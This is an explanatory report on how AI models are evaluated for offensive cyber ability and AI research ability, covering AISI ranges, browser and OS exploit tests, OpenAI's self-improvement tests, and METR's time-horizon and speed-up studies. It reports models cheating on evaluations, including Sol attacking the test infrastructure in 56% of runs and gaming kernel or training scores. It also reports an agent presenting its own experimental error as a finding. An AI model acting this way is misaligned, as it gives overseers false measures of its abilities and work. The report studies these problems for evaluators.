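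Models sometimes cheat on cyber tests by taking routes the evaluators didn't intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To test for cheating, OpenAI simulated ExploitGym's environment and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Cheating makes a score a poor measure of the assigned skill. But breaking into the test infrastructure also takes hacking ability, so evaluators who throw out such runs may underestimate the model.

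A model can also benefit from an earlier attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on another model's progress against the same system. If evaluators don't restore a system between runs, they may credit the second model with the first one's work. Attackers could also build on an earlier break-in at a company that has only partly cleaned up after it.

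Scoring rules also affect the results. ExploitBench combines five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any one of them succeeds completely. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts would therefore get full marks on about 67% of the flaws. This scoring is fair for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous if the first failed attempt would alert the defenders.

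### Remembered flaws and new ones

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. In the task where it recalled a different published flaw, the attack worked because the test used an old version of V8 that still had the flaw. An up-to-date browser would have been safe from it. The perfect score therefore overstates what Astra could do to up-to-date software.

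Contamination makes ExploitBench an unreliable measure of a model's skill with unfamiliar flaws, but the benchmark overstates the danger to unpatched software much less. Remembering how to exploit old flaws is itself a dangerous ability, because an attacker can use a remembered exploit against unpatched software just as well as one the model worked out.

To measure skill separately from memory, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control of the program much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Memory therefore can't account for all of Astra's ability. But with only 20 flaws, each one changes the score by five percentage points. A later model may also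 have been trained on information about all of them, so OpenAI will have to keep replacing the test.

SRE-Bench avoids contamination by using privately written programs. But its 262 challenges come from only 19 programs, so a model that understands one version of a program will probably understand the others. If results for the same program have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect makes the 262 challenges statistically equivalent to about 35 independent ones.

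Models are less likely to have memorized the flaws in Sandbox Bench, because all but one were unknown to the public. Astra succeeded 10 times out of 22, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 68%. Sol succeeded only once, so Astra's improvement over it is very unlikely to be luck. Astra beat four of the five runtimes, which are programs that run other code, but only five of the 14 programs for reading files.

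### Why Irregular and OpenAI got different results

Irregular and OpenAI both tested Astra on real, current software. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, meaning one with all its usual protections in place. In tests by OpenAI's own staff, it broke into a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

Irregular's most reassuring finding was that Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. It had solved 39% of the Hard ones. If the Elite challenges had been no harder, Astra would have had about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably were harder for it. But even if the seven were independent trials from a larger set of similar challenges, Astra's success rate on that set could plausibly be as high as 35%. The failures would also be weaker evidence of safety if nobody could have solved the challenges.

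The browser tests show most clearly how the set-up affected the results. In Irregular's test, Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which stops a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer, so the test couldn't show whether Astra could get past it. A complete attack on an ordinary browser would also have to get past the sandbox.

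OpenAI tested the complete attack. It gave Astra the browser's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that can work on parts of a problem. OpenAI's experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

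An automatic check would have recorded a success after 29 hours. The exploit worked, but the target was weaker than the evaluators thought, and noticing this required people who knew the product.

In the operating-system test, Astra started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control within 12 hours. It found several previously unknown flaws in the process.

Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, and its report on Astra doesn't give the number of agents or hours allowed for each challenge. Extra agents can help a lot, because only one of them has to find a way in. If each of 64 agents had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. If 64 agents were only as effective as ten independent ones, the chance would be about 40%.

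These results don't show which difference mattered most. The agents, time, internet access and source code could all have helped, and OpenAI may have chosen easier products. A direct comparison would test Astra on the seven Elite challenges with OpenAI's set-up, or on OpenAI's two targets with Irregular's.

Irregular's negative result could have ruled out only that Astra would reliably break the hardest targets under Irregular's conditions. Astra could still have reached OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns what a model can do with the right tools and access. Many criminal groups, and any government, could afford to run dozens of agents for two days. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's result alone, it might have rated Astra too low. OpenAI had already said in August that it couldn't rule out Critical.

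OpenAI's positive result also has limits. One route to Critical requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes only two successes from what it calls several tests. It doesn't give a success rate, and it withholds the product names while their makers work on fixes, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the targets were. Still, a working attack on the current public version of a hardened browser is much harder to dismiss than a high benchmark score. The tests also barred humans from contributing ideas, so a skilled team working with Astra might do better than Astra did alone.

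### Zero Energy

AISI's ranges show how quickly a negative result can go out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on the weakly defended range, "The Last Ones". Within a few weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks. AISI built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. According to Constantin, the models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them.

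The range in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a simulated company network whose design went through a security review. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A model starts with a connection to the network but no login. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and gives it no further instructions.

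GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished. The 11 runs exclude any that stopped early, which a real attacker would have to count as failures or pay to repeat.

| | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

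GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In AISI's view, these results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. It also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This condition is the least artificial, since real networks also contain mistakes that their designers and reviewers missed.

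Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The network had no old, forgotten systems and no employees to trick. Nobody helped the models, and AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their results. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks, but it is unclear whether these differences made it easier or harder to attack.

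The most important thing missing was a defender. Zero Energy's automated software could block an attack, but there was no person or AI system to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. A model that set off an alarm in its first hour could continue for another 40 hours and get the same score as a model whose attack was undetectable.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 10% chance each hour of catching and removing the intruder. At its median time of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have about a 1% chance of finishing before being caught. GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 20% chance at its median time, and about 57% in its fastest run. A real team's chances would depend on how much detectable activity the model produced. Still, the newer model's speed could matter far more against a defended network than it did on Zero Energy, where both models always succeeded eventually.

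Avoiding detection may also be one of Astra's weaker skills. On Irregular's evasion challenges, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%, although Astra improved on almost everything else. A range with active defenders might therefore have shown a smaller difference between Astra and Sol. RAND recommends including active defenders in tests.

Sol's failure is still no reason for comfort. AISI published it on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A company deciding how to protect its network needed to know about the best model an attacker could use, and by then that was no longer Sol. AISI has so far reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test models from other companies.

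AISI's estimates of the pace of progress have gone out of date almost as quickly. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. Three months later, it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth.

These figures come from a narrow set of tasks and don't measure growth in the damage attackers can do. AISI also found that raising the limits on computing power changes how fast models appear to improve, so a doubling time depends partly on the limit evaluators choose.

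### People with and without AI

AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. No published randomized trial on the scale of Active Site's laboratory study seems to have compared people attacking a defended network with and without AI. Controlled evidence on defenders is also limited.

For novices, this matters less than it does in biology. If a model can complete an attack when given only a goal, anyone who can give it that goal has roughly the model's chance of success. Under the conditions of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would raise the chance of taking over Zero Energy by at least about 78 percentage points for someone who had almost no chance of doing it by hand. They would need a version without safeguards and would have to set it up properly. RAND notes that some non-technical users may still find an AI coding agent daunting to install, but that this obstacle is shrinking,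 partly because chatbots can help.

The model's own success rate isn't enough to estimate uplift for experts. A skilled team might get into Zero Energy without the model, given enough time, in which case the model would mainly save them weeks of work. To measure uplift, researchers could have professional teams attack one network with AI and a similar one without it, then compare how often and how quickly they succeeded.

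Competitions provide weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI's advantage was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. AI mainly made elite hackers faster, and they kept an advantage on the hardest problems. This is plausible, but unless the organisers assign AI at random, the teams that use it may differ in skill or effort from those that don't.

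Some evidence also comes from outside the tests, including accidents during testing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. A benchmark of unknown browser flaws would not have measured that ability, so an evaluator who concentrated on such flaws could have missed it.

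Martin also reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. The attackers were using software designed for security testing, along with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the increase could reflect better recognition of AI's involvement, since the NCSC can only count the attacks it knows about.

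According to the NCSC, these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. In the uplift formula, an attack's chance of success may have barely changed. But if cheaper attacks lead criminals to make ten times as many, with the same chance of success and the same damage each time, the expected harm is ten times as great even if the uplift for each attack is zero.

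Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches after its browser and operating-system tests, then sent the findings to the software's maintainers. The fixes protect only the organisations that install them. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-assisted attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

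## Can AI systems do AI research when tested on research tasks?

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack in a test, but evaluators can't give it the whole job of building a better AI model. Training a leading model takes months and an enormous amount of computing power, and the value of a research decision may become clear only at the end. Evaluators therefore test pieces of the work and use the results to try to predict whether a model could speed up AI research or take it over.

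Progress could become much faster if AI systems took over AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. But an AI system could speed up research long before it could take it over. OpenAI's High threshold covers speeding up research, and its Critical threshold covers fully automating it, including deciding what to study.

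### Why evaluators test pieces of the work

A researcher with an idea for a better training method designs an experiment, writes the code, trains a small model, works out why the results look strange, and decides whether to try the idea on a large model. A program can check whether the code runs, how fast it runs and how well the small model scores, but it can't easily check whether the idea was worth trying.

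Most tests therefore cover the technical steps. Some ask a model to debug an experiment, and others ask it to write kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, because faster kernels reduce the computing time every experiment needs. Tests use small training runs in place of large ones that would cost too much to repeat. Asking a model to reproduce a published result tests whether it can build a working system from an incomplete description, and its result can be compared with the original. SecureBio's ReproBAIT does this for biological AI tools.

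This choice of tasks probably makes the models look more capable than they are, because the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train a model to do. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that this method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction.

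### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI introduced its current set of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and used it again for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Finds and resolves bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | Share of the training time removed |
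| PostTrainBench Lite | Gives a small pretrained model further training | Progress towards a finished version of that model |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves 72 machine-learning problems, such as competition tasks | Rank among strong reference solutions |

The debugging test comes closest to researchers' daily work. It uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours to days to solve. Finding such bugs requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure, so OpenAI expects progress here to be an early sign of wider research ability. The test also includes six alignment tasks, in which a model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment with no hint about what to look for.

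Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI describes this as a meaningful improvement over Sol, but it is below the indicative threshold for High. Each bug accounts for 2.4 percentage points. If the 41 were a random sample of similar bugs, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be between 63% and 88%, so a narrow miss on this test would be weak evidence that a model is below High.

Researchers had already found and fixed all 41 bugs in the test, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. A model told to look for a bug also has an advantage over a researcher who has a strange result and doesn't yet suspect one.

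For the small training task, the model gets one H100, a powerful AI chip, and tries to reach a target level of performance as fast as possible. OpenAI calculates:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

A score of 0% means no improvement, and a score of 100% would mean training a model in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. A score of 50% means twice the original speed, 75% means four times and 87.5% means eight times, so a small increase near the top of the scale can mean a large gain in speed.

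Astra beat Sol on this task. OpenAI cautions that the task doesn't show whether a model can design and operate training runs at the largest scale, or reduce their risks beforehand. One reason for caution is that some methods may help only large models, and a test on one chip can't show whether a model would discover them.

PostTrainBench Lite covers the next stage, in which developers turn a pretrained model into a useful one. The agent gets a small open model, one H100, internet access and five hours. It has to choose the data and training method, and use intermediate results to decide what to try next. There are 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The score is:

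(agent's result − original result) / (reference result − original result)

The reference is an existing instruction-trained version of the model. If the original scores 20%, the reference 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent earns 0.75. OpenAI caps the score at 1, so an agent whose version scores 80% earns no more than one whose version matches the reference. This makes the test better at detecting competent work than at detecting the ability to outdo existing methods, which would matter more for self-improvement.

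Scores on MLE-Bench Revised are also hard to compare with human ability. OpenAI uses extra computing power to generate strong solutions, then ranks the model's solution among them, so a model in the middle of that ranking may be doing excellent work. OpenAI considers this version closer to saturation than the original, although it gives more information about differences between models.

### Cheating and impossible tasks

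A model can raise its score without doing the research. In the kernel test, it might do the calculation on the wrong processor or trick the software that measures speed. In the post-training test, it might train on the exam questions. OpenAI uses an AI judge to check for such cheating in PostTrainBench Lite and gives a score of 0 when the judge finds it. Missed cheating raises the average score, and false positives lower it.

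METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation. METR now uses both software and human reviewers to search for suspicious runs, and several people check the flagged runs before it finalises the scores.

Impossible tasks can lower a model's score without showing that it lacks research ability. OpenAI stopped using an older test, OPQA, after a review found that some of its problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions. Flawed tests are common enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now reviews other people's benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's October reviews verified one benchmark and found three flawed, with too little information to judge another four.

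A few bad tasks can greatly change the score on a small test. Suppose that four of the nine bugs Astra failed to solve were impossible. Its score on the solvable ones would be 32 out of 37, or 86%. If instead four of its 32 successes came from cheating, its real score would be 28 out of 41, or 68%. If both were true, it would be 28 out of 37, or 76%, close to the reported score. Because such errors can nearly cancel out, a plausible total doesn't prove that the individual results are sound.

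### METR's time horizon

OpenAI's scores use different scales, so they can't show how quickly research ability is improving overall. METR compares models by their 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

METR hires skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With human time t, horizon h and a number β that describes how quickly success falls on longer tasks, the curve is:

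P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 24-hour one. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, so the model may finish much faster than a person would.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

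METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on the plot at four months. The latest horizons are so long that METR has trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks.

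METR had too few long tasks and little data on how long people needed for them. It had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. That is two working days, whereas many research projects take months.

Errors in human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look quicker. METR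 notes that the horizons may instead be too long, because the people it hires are new to each task and someone already familiar with the project would probably need less time.

Even when the trend is steady, equal proportional increases in task length can differ in difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasting by extending the trend assumes that the next tenfold increase will be about as hard as the average past one.

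*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially while judgement lagged behind. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

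METR no longer relies on task scores alone for the strongest models. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. It based the comparison mainly on a version of the NanoGPT task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR's fuller assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, drew on much more of the company's internal information.

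### Real work is messier

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can grade. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

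Two months later, OpenAI published more detailed results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. So an agent that can do some tasks lasting days may still fail more than half of those lasting two to four hours.

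Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam extrapolates METR's time horizons to newer models and compares them with AI companies' internal data. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

The large gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employee could hand over to an agent. The exact ratios are less convincing, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on a general index, and the tasks inside the companies were different. Success rates at work also depend on which tasks people assign, so if researchers give better agents harder tasks, the agents can improve without succeeding much more often.

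### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design, research planning and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

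A debugging test may not show whether a model will notice bugs in its own experiments. Astra is good at finding bugs when asked to, but in a pilot experiment it gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It didn't recognise the mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, which is one of the harder parts of research. They were also worse at picking up patterns from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics, but the model produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

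Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A model could meet most of the requirements and still produce no acceptable work, because one serious mistake can spoil an otherwise good report. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task before the October report because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing all the remaining tasks even as they take over more of Epoch's work.

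The test is small, with 11 tasks in the October version. Epoch studies AI but doesn't build leading models, so the test's results are better evidence about research judgement than about whether a model could improve a training run.

### Two ways to read a middling score

When a model does well on technical tasks and badly on judgement, some people conclude that poor judgement will limit how much it can speed up research, because faster coding is of little use if the model chooses poor experiments and misunderstands the results. Others conclude that the model could already speed up research a lot, because researchers spend so much of their time on technical tasks.

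Both views are plausible, because judgement can limit progress and still leave room for an enormous speedup. If AI removes a fraction f of the time a project takes, the project goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. If judgement takes 20% of the time and AI does everything else instantly, the project can go at most five times as fast.

Suppose AI helps only with debugging and cuts the time it takes by 78%. A project would go about 18% faster if debugging took 20% of the total time, and about 64% faster if it took half. Astra's score would be the same in both cases, because the debugging test doesn't measure how researchers spend their time.

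People also have to check the model's work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If the researcher has to redo every failed attempt from scratch, the agent saves an average of 83 minutes per task before checking. It saves time overall only if checking takes less than that on average. Checking may take seconds when a task has an obvious right answer, but a subtle experiment may take almost as long to check as to do.

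Saving researchers a lot of time might not speed up progress much if experiments have to wait for chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent AI labour from speeding up research. But he thinks a shortage could still limit progress later, when AI does more of the work.

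## Does AI speed up AI research in practice?

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster at ordinary software work, which is a large part of AI research. Sixteen open-source developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster.

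METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The true effect may have been small, but a large speed-up was very unlikely for these people, tools and projects. One reason for the slowdown may be the quality of AI-written code at the time. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI agent attempting a few of the trial's tasks alone. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer who starts from such code still has to find and fix the problems a reviewer would reject it for.

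Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI today. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because AI companies rely partly on what their staff say about how much AI helps them.

### Why the repeat trial gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's help had grown.

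The trial required developers to do about half of their work without AI. Many no longer wanted to, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A few such omissions can change a trial's result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of 25%. If the developer left the last task out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 10%.

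| Problem in the second trial | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI refuse to take part | Too small |
| Developers hold back the tasks AI would help with most | Too small |
| Developers abandon tasks when they can't use AI | Too small, if they abandon the ones that are slowest by hand |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Either way, depending on how they count the waiting time |
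| The finished work differs in quality | Too large if AI's work is worse, too small if it is better |
| Developers pick different kinds of task when they have AI | Unclear, because hours saved may not match the value of the work |

METR thinks the refusals and the held-back tasks affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the trial probably missed the heaviest users of AI, who may most resemble the staff of an AI company.

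A trial that compares hours per task would also not measure the gain from running several agents at once. If a developer runs three agents in parallel and each finishes its task in an hour, each task may take as long as before, but the developer completes three times as much work.

METR is considering other designs, each with drawbacks. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody could withhold any, but developers would then no longer be working on problems they had chosen. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while, but persuading them will probably get harder as the tools improve and people have more to give up.

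### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a perfect trial of programming tasks wouldn't show how much faster research goes. Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work five times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Ten hours of work then take 5.2 hours: four for the unchanged part and 1.2 for the rest. The whole becomes about 1.9 times as fast. In general, if a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times as fast:

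overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/s]

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas, with labour and computing power equally important, the pace at which researchers find better methods is proportional to:

√(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, 1.9 times as much labour makes methods improve only about 1.4 times as fast. Models also improve because developers keep increasing the computing power they use for training. If methods normally account for half of all progress, the fivefold gain on most of the work in this example speeds up overall progress by about 20%, half the speedup in methods.

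Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation in reverse. If AI has doubled the overall pace, methods must be advancing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring those numbers gives a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast to keep up the doubled pace.

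The formula above assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work, so it can underestimate AI's benefit if it leads them to work on different things. An Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

Suppose the researcher in the example now spends eight hours out of ten on work that AI makes five times as fast. The same work would take 42 hours by hand, so the researcher could honestly report being 4.2 times as fast. Last year's mix of work would still go only 1.9 times as fast. If the researcher chooses well, the real gain is somewhere between the two, because the additional experiments have some value, but not enough to justify the time they would have taken without AI.

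METR's Thomas Kwa applies similar reasoning to code. If other work strictly limits how much code a company can use, and that work used to take half of everyone's time, faster coding could at most double the company's output. A larger rise would suggest that staff had changed what they do, or that some of the additional code was of little use. One commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

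### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It's hard to infer from AI's effect on individual tasks how much it speeds up research, so it makes sense to measure the pace of progress directly. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR didn't ask to test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

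METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress because it had no similar company without AI to compare it with. Anthropic keeps a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR looked at how fast new models' scores rose after October 2025 and how fast they had risen since March 2024. It also had scores for unreleased models and the dates when each model became available to most employees.

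In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

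The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa also mentions a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025. If that stretch was bad luck, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

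The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that these models make it untenable to argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the usual pace before and after it, though someone looking only at public models could still argue for one.

METR also had evidence other than the index. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or three times. It is reasonable to believe progress sped up, but the public evidence is too weak to distinguish a modest acceleration from a very large one.

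The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because models do much worse on research that requires judgement. Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast while models' ability to choose a good research direction improved more slowly.

### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times its earlier level, AI's effect would be a factor of about 1.2, and if the pace tripled, about 2.1.

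The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration.

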